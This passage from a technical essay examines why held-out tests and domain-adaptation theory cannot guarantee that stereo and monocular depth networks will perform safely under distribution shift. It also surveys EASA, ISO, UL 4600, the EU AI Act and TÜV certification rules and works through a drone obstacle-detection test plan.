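| λ, the joint error | Add up one model's errors in S and T. λ is the lowest sum that any single model in the class achieves. | Labelled data from both domains |

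In a hypothetical case with a source error of 1%, a divergence of 0.1 and a joint error of 2%, the target error is at most 1% + 5% + 2% = 8%.

To estimate the divergence, a developer trains a second classifier to tell which domain an input comes from. If it is wrong on a share a of source inputs and a share b of target inputs, the estimate is 2(1 − a − b). This is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. At 2, half the divergence is 1, so the bound allows an error of 100% or more. A deep network could probably separate SceneFlow's flying objects from KITTI's photographs almost perfectly. The estimate also depends on the class of models used. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) shows two mixed sets of points that a linear classifier cannot tell apart but a more flexible one separates fairly well, so the divergence is larger for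 flexible models.

The estimate also needs a correction for sample size, which is enormous for large networks. For m unlabelled inputs from each domain, at confidence 1 − δ, Ben-David and colleagues add

4√[(2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m]

to the bound. V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class of models can label in every possible way. If V is one million and the developer has a million images from each domain, the correction is about 21, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 10 trillion images from each domain. The bound is therefore useful for showing what matters, but nobody can calculate a failure rate for a stereo network from it.

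Depth is a number rather than a yes-or-no answer, so it needs the version of the bound that Redko and colleagues describe for numerical outputs. That version requires an error measure that obeys the triangle inequality. Average disparity error qualifies if it has an upper limit, but the bad-pixel rate violates the inequality. With a 3-pixel threshold, disparities of 10 and 12 pixels count as agreeing, as do 12 and 14, but 10 and 14 count as different.

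Most of the bounds in the survey contain a term like λ, which developers cannot estimate without some target labels. A monocular network shows why λ matters. If a camera photographs a 1:87 model town from positions matching those of a camera in the real town, the two sets of images are identical apart from lens effects, so the divergence is zero. But every distance differs by a factor of 87, so no single-image network can be right in both towns, and λ is as large as it can be. A stereo network with the same baseline in both towns would not have this problem, because the disparities in the model town would be 87 times as large.

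Some training methods try to reduce the divergence by making the features of source and target images more similar, but this does not change λ. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) compares methods on image datasets where background, gender or colour happens to predict the label. Most existing methods did poorly on the target domain, and some did worse than ordinary training. The paper's explanation is that matching the distributions can align the backgrounds instead of the objects.

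### Guarantees that no method can give

A cleverer method might seem able to avoid these terms. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that might make learning in a new domain possible:

- The inputs in the two domains have similar distributions.
- A single model exists that has a low error in both.
- The same input has the same correct answer in both, which theorists call covariate shift.

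They proved that the second and third assumptions are not enough without the first, and that the first and third are not enough without the second. This holds for every method that has no target labels. In Redko and colleagues' statement of the theorems, there are domains where, for any method and any amount of source data and unlabelled target data, some set of target labels gives the method an error rate of at least one half, with a probability of at least one half.

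One of the survey's examples uses evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points form the source domain and are all labeled 0, while the even-numbered points form the target domain and are all labeled 1. Any stretch of the line contains nearly equal shares of both domains, so the divergence between them is tiny. Covariate shift holds because no point has two different labels. The rule "always 0" fits the source perfectly but mislabels the target points.

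Unlabelled target inputs do help in some cases. Redko and colleagues describe a simple problem that a learner cannot solve with any amount of labelled source data unless it also sees target inputs. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that the total amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. In some settings, though, most of that data can be unlabelled target inputs, which are much cheaper.

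These theorems concern the worst case, so they are compatible with the good transfer that stereo researchers have measured, such as WAFT-Stereo's leading ETH3D result after training only on rendered pairs. They show that such transfer cannot be guaranteed with neither target labels nor an assumption about how the domains are related.

### When only the mix of conditions changes

Reweighting the test results to match the mix of conditions in use gives a correct failure rate if the test includes every condition that occurs in use and the network's chance of failure in each condition has not changed.

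Even when both assumptions hold, reweighting makes the estimate less precise. Suppose a test has 10,000 independent images, 100 of them foggy, and the vehicle will spend half its time in fog. Each foggy image then gets a weight of 50 (50% ÷ 1%) and each clear one a weight of about 0.5. The weighted average is only about as precise as an unweighted average over 396 images.

It is hard to check that the chance of failure has not changed. Ben David and colleagues showed that two tasks can look the same in the available data even though reweighting the training set greatly helps in one and badly harms in the other. Something similar could happen if a developer gives more weight to the few tunnel scenes in a monocular network's rendered training set because the vehicle will often drive through tunnels. This helps if the rendered tunnels are the right size, but if they are half size, the network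 learns to halve the distances. The developer could not tell which case applies from unlabelled photographs of real tunnels.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a statistical certificate held under both kinds of change, using short text requests to a digital assistant instead of depth images. A classifier identified what the user wanted, and a gate let through only the answers it rated reliable enough. Under the certificate, at least 90% of the answers let through should have been correct.

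One set of tests raised the share of requests that matched none of the assistant's functions from 6.25% in the original pool to 30%. Another set left the requests unchanged but turned some of the classifier's confident, correct answers into errors.

| Change | Response | Correct answers among those let through | Share of requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% unsupported requests | Keep the old threshold | 75.3% | not given |
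| 30% unsupported requests | Reweight with the true proportions | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% unsupported requests | Reweight with estimated proportions | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% of confident answers now wrong | Certify again with new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% of confident answers now wrong | Certify again with new labels | no certificate | 0% |

Reweighting corrected for the first kind of change only when Priye and colleagues supplied the true proportions, and even then more than half of the requests went unanswered. With estimated proportions, precision stayed below the certified 90%. The second kind of change requires new labels, because the inputs stay the same and reweighting by them does not help.

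Another test used a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and tracked two signals for signs of change. When 2.5% of the confident answers had become wrong, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 requests only 11.3% of the time, so most of the affected answers would have gone out before anyone noticed.

The percentages come from text data and do not apply to depth networks. But the second kind of change can also happen to stereo cameras. If a knock turns one camera sideways by a tenth of a degree, every disparity shifts by about 1.3 pixels (for a focal length of 720 pixels). The pictures still look normal, but the computed distance to a car 50 m away becomes about 60 m or 43 m, depending on the direction of the turn.

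Monitoring is even slower when failures are rare. If a network's failure rate doubles from one in 10,000 scenes to two in 10,000, a test that counts failures in 100,000 newly labelled, independent scenes, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would detect the change about 84% of the time.

### Margins from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a safety margin. For distances to obstacles, it could work like this:

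1. Collect N labelled scenes from the conditions of use.
2. For each scene, record the largest factor by which the network overestimates the distance to any obstacle.
3. Sort the N factors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
4. In use, divide every estimated distance by that factor.

For a new scene from the same distribution, the probability that the margin is too small is at most ε, regardless of how the network works. With 400 scenes and ε = 5%, the margin is the 381st smallest factor. The lowest ε that 400 scenes can guarantee is 1/401, or about 0.25%, and a risk of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 scenes. An inaccurate network gets a wide margin, which may make the vehicle brake for obstacles that are far away.

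Like the zero-failure bound, this guarantee covers only the distribution that supplied the N scenes. A robot can encounter views outside that distribution even if it stays in the same building, because its own decisions determine what its cameras see. Human drivers seldom stop half a metre from a parked lorry, so their recordings contain few views from that distance. A car that overestimates distances may stop that close and face larger disparities than any in the test. If engineers then correct the estimates, the car takes different paths, and its views change again.

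In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) call this closed-loop distribution shift and present a way to allow for it. Their four-legged robot's perception system draws 3D boxes around obstacles. For each of about 400 rooms, they calculated how much the boxes had to grow to enclose every obstacle from every viewpoint, and used that amount as the room's score. They applied the conformal calculation to these room scores. Because each score covers the worst viewpoint, it doesn't matter which path the robot takes. For a new room, the probability that an obstacle sticks out of its enlarged box from any viewpoint is at most ε. They made the margin slightly wider than in step 3 so that this bound would hold for 99% of the possible sets of calibration rooms.

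Large boxes could leave the robot with nowhere to go. But if the enlarged boxes contain the obstacles from every viewpoint, any point outside the boxes from even one viewpoint must be free. The robot therefore treats only the overlap of successive boxes as occupied, and this overlap shrinks quickly as the robot moves.

Dixit and colleagues tested the method in 100 new simulated rooms with up to five chairs each. The rate of missed obstacles stayed below ε for every value they tried. It exceeded ε every time when the margins were based on the average over viewpoints instead of the worst case. Their method improved safety by up to 40% over the alternatives in simulation and in trials with the real robot, but the robot completed somewhat fewer tasks.

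The result is good evidence that a certificate can remain valid when the robot's behaviour changes. The guarantee requires that new rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms and that nothing in them moves. "Every viewpoint" means a fixed set of sampled positions, because checking every possible position is impossible. For a car on a public road, the worst case over all positions and all movements of other road users might require margins too wide to drive with.

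### Accepting or rejecting a new set of images

Another approach is to check the new domain before relying on any guarantee. In testable learning with distribution shift, an algorithm receives labelled training data and unlabelled inputs from the new domain. It then either rejects the new domain or returns a model with a proven limit on its error there. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) introduced the idea for classification, and notes that learning is hopeless if the two domains are unrelated. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended it to neural networks with numerical outputs, which is closer to depth estimation. Their definition has two parts:

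- **Soundness:** if the algorithm accepts, then with high probability the model's error in the new domain is at most the best achievable training error, plus λ, plus a small ε.
- **Completeness:** if the inputs in the two domains have the same distribution, the algorithm accepts with high probability.

The algorithm builds features from the training inputs and the new inputs, then compares how these features vary together in each group. If the patterns match closely enough, a model that fits the training data has to behave similarly on the new inputs. The only assumption this requires about the new domain is a limit on the size of the correct outputs.

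The guarantee still includes the joint error λ, so the algorithm could accept photographs of the model town and return distances that are wrong by a factor of 87. The definition requires acceptance only when the two input distributions are identical, so an algorithm could also satisfy it while rejecting harmless changes, for example by rejecting KITTI's streets after any change in the weather.

Current stereo networks are also far too large for these methods. For standard networks with one hidden layer, the running time grows at a manageable rate. For a broader class of deep networks, the exponent in the running time contains k√k·2^(t−1)/ε, where k is the number of neurons in the first layer and t is the depth. With 100 neurons, a depth of 5 and ε = 0.1, this term is 160,000, so the upper bound on the number of steps is around 2^160,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

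Even a fast version would need images from the new domain. It could assess a city where a car has already recorded unlabelled video, but not a kind of weather that no camera in the fleet has yet recorded.

### Does a better in-domain score mean a better score elsewhere?

The theory allows for large drops in performance, but measured drops often follow a regular pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on a held-out in-domain test with its accuracy in another domain. After rescaling both accuracies to spread out values near 0% and 100%, they often found that the models lay close to a straight line, so that in-domain accuracy closely predicted accuracy in the other domain.

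| In-domain images | Images from the other domain | Models | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | A newly collected set of the same kind | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | The same photographs with simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered objects | Rendered objects with changed light and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
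| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

The models for the rendered objects estimated the objects' poses, which makes this the closest of the tasks to depth estimation. Differences in architecture, training time and training data size mostly moved models along the line rather than off it. Where such a line exists, a developer who improves the in-domain score can expect the out-of-domain score to improve too.

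As with simulated weather, a high correlation between scores in the two domains helps to rank models but does not give their failure rates. To estimate those rates, the developer also needs the line that relates the two sets of scores, and can fit it only with labelled data from the other domain.

Under some changes in conditions, accuracy on the new data has no linear relationship to accuracy on the original data. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals, then tested them on samples from another hospital that stained and photographed its samples differently. Models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images also broke the linear relationship, but adding simulated fog did not.

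Stereo results are mixed. Across the five SceneFlow-trained networks compared earlier, from RAFT-Stereo to FoundationStereo, the R² between error on SceneFlow and error on real images (without rescaling) is 0.93 on Middlebury, 0.47 on KITTI 2012, 0.34 on KITTI 2015 and 0.06 on ETH3D. Five networks are too few for a firm estimate.

When a network learns a shortcut, its accuracy in a new domain can fall as its training accuracy rises. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) demonstrates this with artificial data in which shape determines the label and colour usually agrees with it. In the new domain, colour disagrees with the label as often as it agreed in training. As colour's agreement with the label in training rose to 98%, an ordinary model's training accuracy approached 99%, while its accuracy in the new domain fell to 14%. A model that used only shape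 stayed near 85% in both.

Object detectors trained on photographs behave similarly. In *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025), strengthening the link between vehicle type and colour in the data from 0.75 to 0.9 raised the truck score by 4.2% on a test set with the same bias but lowered it by 21% on an unbiased one. A held-out test with the same bias would therefore have given a higher score to the detector that did worse on unbiased data. MonoDepth relies on a similar shortcut when it uses the point where a car meets the road to estimate depth, which fails when the camera tilts.

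### Checking depth against the second image

Stereo has an advantage over most of the tasks in this theory, because geometry ties the correct answer to the images. The formula Z = fB/d holds in a snowstorm in a new city just as it did in the test. If the calibration is right, only the matching can go wrong, and part of the matching can be checked without labels.

The usual check compares the colour of each pixel at (x, y) in the left image with the colour of the pixel at (x − d, y) in the right image, where d is the estimated disparity. A second check estimates disparity separately for each image and tests whether the two estimates agree. On a brick wall or a leafy tree in good light, a wrong disparity usually leads to a visibly different patch, so the checks catch most large errors. A developer could run them on millions of unlabelled images from a new city.

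They fail on the same surfaces that cause trouble for matching itself. These examples use the camera from before, with f = 720 and fB = 388.8:

- **Blank surfaces.** A white wall 10 m away has a disparity of 38.9 pixels. If the network reports 20 m, the colour check compares one white patch with another and finds no difference.
- **Repetitive patterns.** The bars of a fence 10 m away, spaced 10 cm apart, are 7.2 pixels apart in the image. A match that is off by one bar puts the fence at 8.4 m or 12.3 m. The colours agree, and so do the two disparity maps if both contain the same mistake.
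- **Reflective surfaces.** Suppose a flat mirror 5 m away reflects a wall that appears to be 12 m away. An estimate of 12 m passes the colour check, and the correct estimate for the glass, 5 m, fails it.
- **Transparent surfaces.** The distance of a window's glass and that of the room behind it can both pass the check, which cannot show which of the two the robot would hit.

A mirror illustrates the two-worlds argument with a single pair of images. A mirror reflecting the room and an open doorway onto a second room can look identical to both cameras, but a robot can drive only through the doorway. A third camera would not help, because the reflection in a flat mirror has the same geometry as a real room from every position. Cues outside the reflection, such as a frame, might reveal the mirror, but recognizing it from them again depends on learned knowledge.

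Correct estimates can also fail the checks. A point visible to only one camera has no match in the other image, and a raindrop on one lens changes the colours but not the distance. If one camera turns sideways by a tenth of a degree, the network still finds the right match and both checks pass, but the distance is wrong because the calibration no longer holds.

A monocular network has no second image, so a developer has to compare successive frames from the moving camera. The distance the car travelled between frames takes the place of the baseline. This check is weakest for what lies straight ahead, because points in the direction of travel hardly move in the image. A car in front driving at the same speed does not move in the image at all, just like an object infinitely far away.

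Unlabelled images can still set a lower limit on the error. If two stereo networks' disparities for the same pixel differ by more than 6 pixels, at least one network must be wrong by more than 3. If this happens at 8% of the pixels in a new city, the two networks' bad-pixel rates add up to at least 8%, so the worse network's rate is at least 4%. That would disprove a developer's claim of a 2% rate for both. Agreement sets no upper limit, because both networks may make the same mistake, as the monocular networks often did on HAMMER.

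## What certification rules ask of held-out tests

Applicants for certification still need labelled test data, because unlabelled images can show that a claim about a network's error is false but not that it is true. The main schemes for aircraft, cars and AI products all require labelled test data, but a good score is not enough under any of them. They differ in what else an applicant must show.

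### EASA's learning assurance

Aviation has the most detailed guidance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning in March 2024. Engineers can normally trace each safety requirement for aircraft software to the code that fulfils it, but no line of a depth network's code corresponds to "measure the distance to a mast". EASA therefore asks for evidence about the data and the training process, and calls this part of its guidance "learning assurance".

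The applicant first defines the operational design domain as a set of parameters with ranges, such as altitude, time of day and weather. For a camera, these can include brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The network's domain may be narrower than the aircraft's. If a drone is allowed to fly in light rain but its depth network fails in those conditions, the applicant can exclude rain from the network's domain. The drone then needs another way to avoid obstacles in rain.

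Next, the applicant has to show that the data are complete, meaning they cover the whole domain. EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes, one for each combination of parameter ranges, and counting the data points in each. Eight parameters with four ranges each give 65,536 (4⁸) boxes, so 30,000 images would leave more than half of them empty.

The data must also be representative, which EASA defines as independently sampled from the right distribution. For a single parameter such as altitude, a standard statistical test can compare the data with the expected distribution. EASA warns that such a test may not be thorough enough for images, because nobody can list every possible background.

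For safety-related uses, the test set must share no data points with the training and validation sets. This rule alone would still allow a random split of video frames, so an applicant would need a stricter one, such as separate sites. EASA also warns that changing the data or the training after a poor test result may invalidate the test set, in which case the applicant needs a new one.

EASA then asks for a limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between the error during development and the error in operation. One formula in the Concept Paper puts the gap, with probability 1 − δ, below

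√[(d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n]

where n is the number of training images and d is the VC dimension of the class of models. If d is one million, reducing this limit to one percentage point takes about 125 billion training images. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for neural networks and points to limits calculated from test data instead. A standard one of these needs only about 15,000 independent test images for the same margin at 95% confidence, however large the network is. In practice, then, the held-out test has to supply the guarantee that learning theory cannot yet give for large networks. Both calculations assume that the images come from the same distribution as those in operation.

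The applicant must also test the network with sensor noise, in adverse conditions within the domain such as fog and snow, on inputs from outside the domain, and on inputs designed to mislead it. After converting the network to run on the aircraft's hardware, the applicant repeats the held-out test.

The performance tests must cover all pairs of ODD parameters. The example's eight parameters form 28 pairs, with 448 pairs of ranges to test, far fewer than the 65,536 boxes. But tests that cover every pair could still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as dusk, wet ground and oncoming headlights.

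### What the MLEAP project found

EASA commissioned the research project MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) to find practical ways of meeting these objectives. According to EASA (2024), it ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of EU funding. The French testing institute LNE, Airbus Protect and the software company Numalis carried out the project, working with speech recognition for air traffic control, photographs of aircraft damage, and a collision-avoidance system for drones.

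The *MLEAP* final report, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, identifies more than 15 factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. Ideally, a tool would measure each factor separately, but no method they tested could isolate even a few of them. Every method needed careful expert analysis, and the experiments on speech data gave no useful results. They also warn that some measures meant to predict how well a network generalises are negatively correlated with its actual generalisation.

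Galibert and colleagues dismiss few methods and recommend combining several. They suggest using the ODD to plan data collection, then using the trained network's behaviour to find gaps in the data. The search for gaps has to use validation data, not the test set.

MLEAP did not test a depth network or settle how applicants should meet EASA's objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) still calls this an open question because EASA does not specify the tools and processes.

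### NPA 2025-07 and ED-324

EASA is turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work with people under human oversight. The comment period closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

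Level 3 covers systems that operate with little or no human supervision. In June, EASA (2026) addressed these systems in a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, which was open for comments until 12 August.

Industry is also writing its own standard for developing and assuring aircraft and ground systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE and SAE International, which develop technical standards for aviation, call it ED-324 and ARP6983 respectively. In August 2025, their slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still listed the standard as a draft and gave a new target of 31 December. A companion document on use cases is due in June 2027. As of early December 2026, applicants in Europe therefore have detailed guidance and drafts, but no finished standard for machine learning.

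### An American study of runway alignment

The United States is at a similar stage. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a June 2026 report sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. It describes work done between 2021 and 2024.

A second report, published by the FAA in July, works through an example close to depth estimation. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, consider a hypothetical aircraft that uses cameras to steer along the centre of the runway after landing. A small network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and its angle to the centre line. The images come from a flight simulator and show one runway in four conditions. The table gives the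 network's average squared error on held-out images, with both outputs combined:

| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The network trained on afternoon images did equally well on afternoon and overcast images, but its squared error was 21 times as high at night, so its typical error was about 4.6 times as large. Training on all four conditions helped, but the average over the whole test set, about 6.4, would still hide the much larger error at night. The test also gives no information about other runways.

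Paul and colleagues do not rest their safety argument on this test alone. They require evidence for three properties:

- **Intent:** the written requirements describe what the aircraft needs.
- **Correctness:** the network meets those requirements under foreseeable conditions. This is where the held-out test counts.
- **Innocuity:** nothing else in the implementation has an unacceptable effect.

The developers and the people who qualify the network must use separate data, so that neither group's work influences the other's. Paul and colleagues still accept that the network may get an ordinary-looking image wrong because it never trained on anything similar, and that other parts of the aircraft may have to detect the error. In their design, three cameras feed three separate copies of the perception system, and the flight computer announces a failure if the three results disagree for ten cycles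 in a row. This rule would miss the error if all three made the same mistake in the dark. The report is research and does not represent FAA policy.

### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle is broken. A stereo network that reports the distance of a reflection instead of the shop window in front of it is an example. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them:

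| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Known** | Test the scenario, then improve the system or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable | Keep the scenario safe when the system changes |
| **Unknown** | Search for such scenarios and show that the risk from those still undiscovered is low enough | No action needed |

Known and unknown hazards need different tests. If engineers know that a white lorry against a bright sky may be a problem, they can stage that scene many times. To estimate the risk from unknown hazards, they need randomly chosen drives under ordinary conditions. If they find no new hazard in 3,000 independent hours, the combined rate of all undiscovered hazards is below one per 1,000 hours at 95% confidence, provided that they would have noticed each one. This limit applies only to the kind of driving they sampled, and they still would not know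 what the remaining hazards are.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI components in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. Developers are expected to manage a dataset much like a safety-related part, by writing requirements for it, analysing how gaps or wrong labels could cause a hazard, checking it, and maintaining it as conditions change. They also have to link their tests to safety requirements. For example, the requirement to stop for a parked lorry might lead to a limit on how much the network may overestimate distances at 50 m. A good D1 score would not show that the network meets this limit, because D1 allows large distance errors at long range.

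UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that operate without a human driver. The developer writes a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. An independent assessor reviews it. The standard does not set a number of test miles or a passing score.

A developer might claim that a car detects stationary obstacles in time to stop, citing a held-out test with no misses in 3,000 encounters. The safety case must also justify the assumptions that connect this result to the claim. Route records can show that the test encounters resemble those the car will meet, and a survey can show that the laser scanner found every obstacle. Software records have to show that the car runs the network that passed the test. The developer must then monitor the car in service to check that the claims remain true.

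UL 4600 lets developers use whatever evidence suits their vehicle, so the result depends heavily on the assessor's skill. An assessor who does not know that neighbouring video frames are nearly identical might accept 3,000 frames as 3,000 encounters.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems without giving any numerical limits. Three of its articles bear directly on held-out tests:

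- **Article 9** requires providers to test against metrics and probability thresholds that they have fixed beforehand.
- **Article 10** requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must suit the place and setting in which people will use the system.
- **Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use.

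*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody has yet defined exactly what "representative" means for complex data such as images. European standards bodies are writing the technical standards that should fill in such details.

The Act applies to aircraft and cars only indirectly. Their own safety laws still govern them, but the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. NPA 2025-07 is part of this process for aviation.

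The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and major obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in late June that the EU Council had given final approval to a package of changes. The package delays the high-risk deadlines, according to National Law Review's *Another Omnibus Package* (2026). The European Commission originally proposed that the obligations start no later than December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

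### Certification by random sampling

TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, gives the held-out test a more central role than the other schemes do. Schweighofer and colleagues describe its audit method, which has three main parts:

1. The developer defines the application domain. The definition covers the intended use, the technical requirements for the inputs, and a procedure for drawing random samples that an outsider could repeat.
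2. The developer sets minimum performance requirements, based on the risks of a wrong output.
3. An independent random sample from the domain is used to test whether the system meets those requirements.

The sampling procedure determines what the score means. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for scratches on metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. In a simple random sample, the system could reach 80% accuracy by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. In a sample with equal numbers of each colour, it would need at least 60% accuracy on the red parts to reach 80% overall.

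The statistical test assumes that the system is not good enough, and the developer has to provide enough evidence to reject that assumption. Suppose the requirement is 90% accuracy and the system gets 94% of the sample right. With 100 samples, a system that was only 90% accurate would do at least this well 11.7% of the time, so the system does not pass at the usual 5% level. With 200 samples, the figure falls to 3.2% and the system passes.

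The best argument for certification by testing is that an auditor can measure a failure rate, with a stated confidence, without understanding how the network works, and a second auditor can repeat the procedure. The method also rules out many of the mistakes that make depth benchmarks unreliable. Schweighofer and colleagues report audits in which developers had put images from the same video into both the training and test sets, simulated conditions with image filters instead of recording them, or planned to use a system across Europe after testing it only in German-speaking countries.

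Even this scheme requires more than a good test result for a certificate. The auditors also examine software security, data protection, monitoring plans and how the system handles unexpected inputs. The scheme is not accredited, and passing it does not replace the official assessment under the AI Act.

### Sampling fog at dusk

Nobody has a list of all the scenes that a drone or car will encounter next year, so an auditor cannot pick them at random, as a factory can pick parts from its production line. The auditor has to construct the sample from routes, timetables and weather records.

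If fog at dusk makes up 0.1% of operating time, even a large random sample contains few such scenes. The auditor could deliberately collect 3,000 of them and give them a weight of 0.1% in the overall result. But that weight is uncertain, because a weather station measures visibility at one place and operators may cancel flights in fog. If the network fails on 10% of these scenes and their true share is 0.5%, they add five failures per 10,000 scenes overall, instead of the one calculated with the 0.1% weight.

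An auditor can avoid this problem by setting the same limit for every condition. If the network fails on fewer than 1% of scenes in each condition, it fails on fewer than 1% in any mixture of those conditions, so the auditor does not need to know how common fog at dusk is.

However, the sampling problem remains within each condition. Fog with a visibility of 50 m is much harder for a camera than fog with a visibility of 500 m, so the result depends on how much of each the sample contains. The auditor could divide the condition further, but each division needs its own test data. Scenes from one foggy evening are also alike. If the auditor counts each evening as one independent trial and each site has ten foggy evenings a year, ten sites would need three years to collect 300 trials, even if fog never covered two sites on the same evening.

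The wording of the domain can also cause trouble. Meteorologists call it fog when visibility is below 1 km, while a drone operator might use the word only below 200 m. Schweighofer and colleagues accept that people will interpret a written definition differently and propose relying on how an average informed user would understand it, but for weather, a visibility limit in metres is safer.

The domain can also drift after the audit. If each condition has passed separately, a change in how often the conditions occur does no harm, but new weather or a knocked camera can invalidate the certified rate. Schweighofer and colleagues list failure to detect such changes among the typical problems they find, and they require monitoring after certification. The original random sample remains a valid measurement of the system and domain as they were during the audit.

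### A stereo obstacle detector for a drone

An invented drone that carries medical samples between clinics shows how these pieces fit together. A stereo network looks for obstacles and can make the drone brake. A remote pilot supervises the flight and can take over, so the system would probably fall under EASA's Level 2. Its ODD is:

- Twelve planned routes over farmland and villages, from April to October
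- Heights of 20 to 60 m and speeds up to 10 m/s
- Daylight, with visibility of at least 2 km and no rain or snow
- Stationary obstacles such as trees, buildings, masts and cranes, but not power cables or other aircraft

The developer first works out which errors are dangerous. At 10 m/s, the drone travels 5 m during a half-second reaction time and another 12.5 m while braking at 4 m/s², so it must start reacting at least 17.5 m from the obstacle. To leave a margin, the developer sets the drone to react when the network's estimate of the distance to an obstacle is 25 m or less.

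The cameras have a focal length of 800 pixels and a baseline of 0.2 m, so fB = 160. The disparity is 9.1 pixels at 17.5 m and 6.4 pixels at 25 m. The drone therefore stops in time only if the network underestimates the disparity by no more than about 2.7 pixels. D1 counts errors of up to 3 pixels as correct, so a network could score perfectly and the drone could still hit a tree.

The test therefore counts an encounter as a miss if the drone comes within 17.5 m of an obstacle before the network reports it within 25 m. The developer also needs a limit on false alarms, because a network that always reported an obstacle would never miss one. The test plan is as follows:

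1. Fix the network's weights, the camera calibration procedure and the 25 m threshold.
2. Draw routes, dates and times at random from the planned timetable. Keep the chosen sites out of the training and validation data.
3. On each flight, have a pilot steer a drone with the same cameras and a laser scanner towards one obstacle near the route, then turn away after passing the 17.5 m point.
4. Run the recordings through the network on the delivery drone's own computer.
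5. Accept the network if it misses none of 3,000 independent obstacles and keeps within the false-alarm limit.
6. Record 300 further encounters for each rare but permitted condition, such as low sun directly ahead, and again accept no misses.

Step 5 supports a miss rate below one in 1,000, and step 6 supports a rate below 1% in each rare condition, both at 95% confidence. At 15 flights a day, the main sample takes 200 days, nearly the whole season from April to October. Flights on the same day share weather, so a careful assessor might ask for more days with fewer flights on each.

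The safety case needs several other claims, most of which the held-out test cannot support:

| Claim | Does the held-out test support it? | Other evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The network misses fewer than one in 1,000 obstacles of the kind sampled | Yes | Checks that the laser scanner found every obstacle |
| It misses fewer than 1% with low sun ahead | Yes, from the extra encounters | Checks that these encounters are independent |
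| It detects a crane put up last week | Only if the sample includes enough cranes | Staged flights towards cranes |
| The drone avoids power cables | No | Cable maps and routes that keep well clear |
| The drone stops within 17.5 m | No | Braking trials with a full load and a tailwind |
| The cameras stay aligned | No | Vibration tests and a calibration check before each flight |
| The drone stays out of fog | No | Visibility measurements and rules for cancelling flights |
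| Next season's flights resemble the sampled ones | No | Flight records and monitoring |

The crane matters because the planned routes already avoid nearby trees and buildings, so the obstacles the drone has to brake for will often be new. A random sample of existing obstacles near the route may include few of these.

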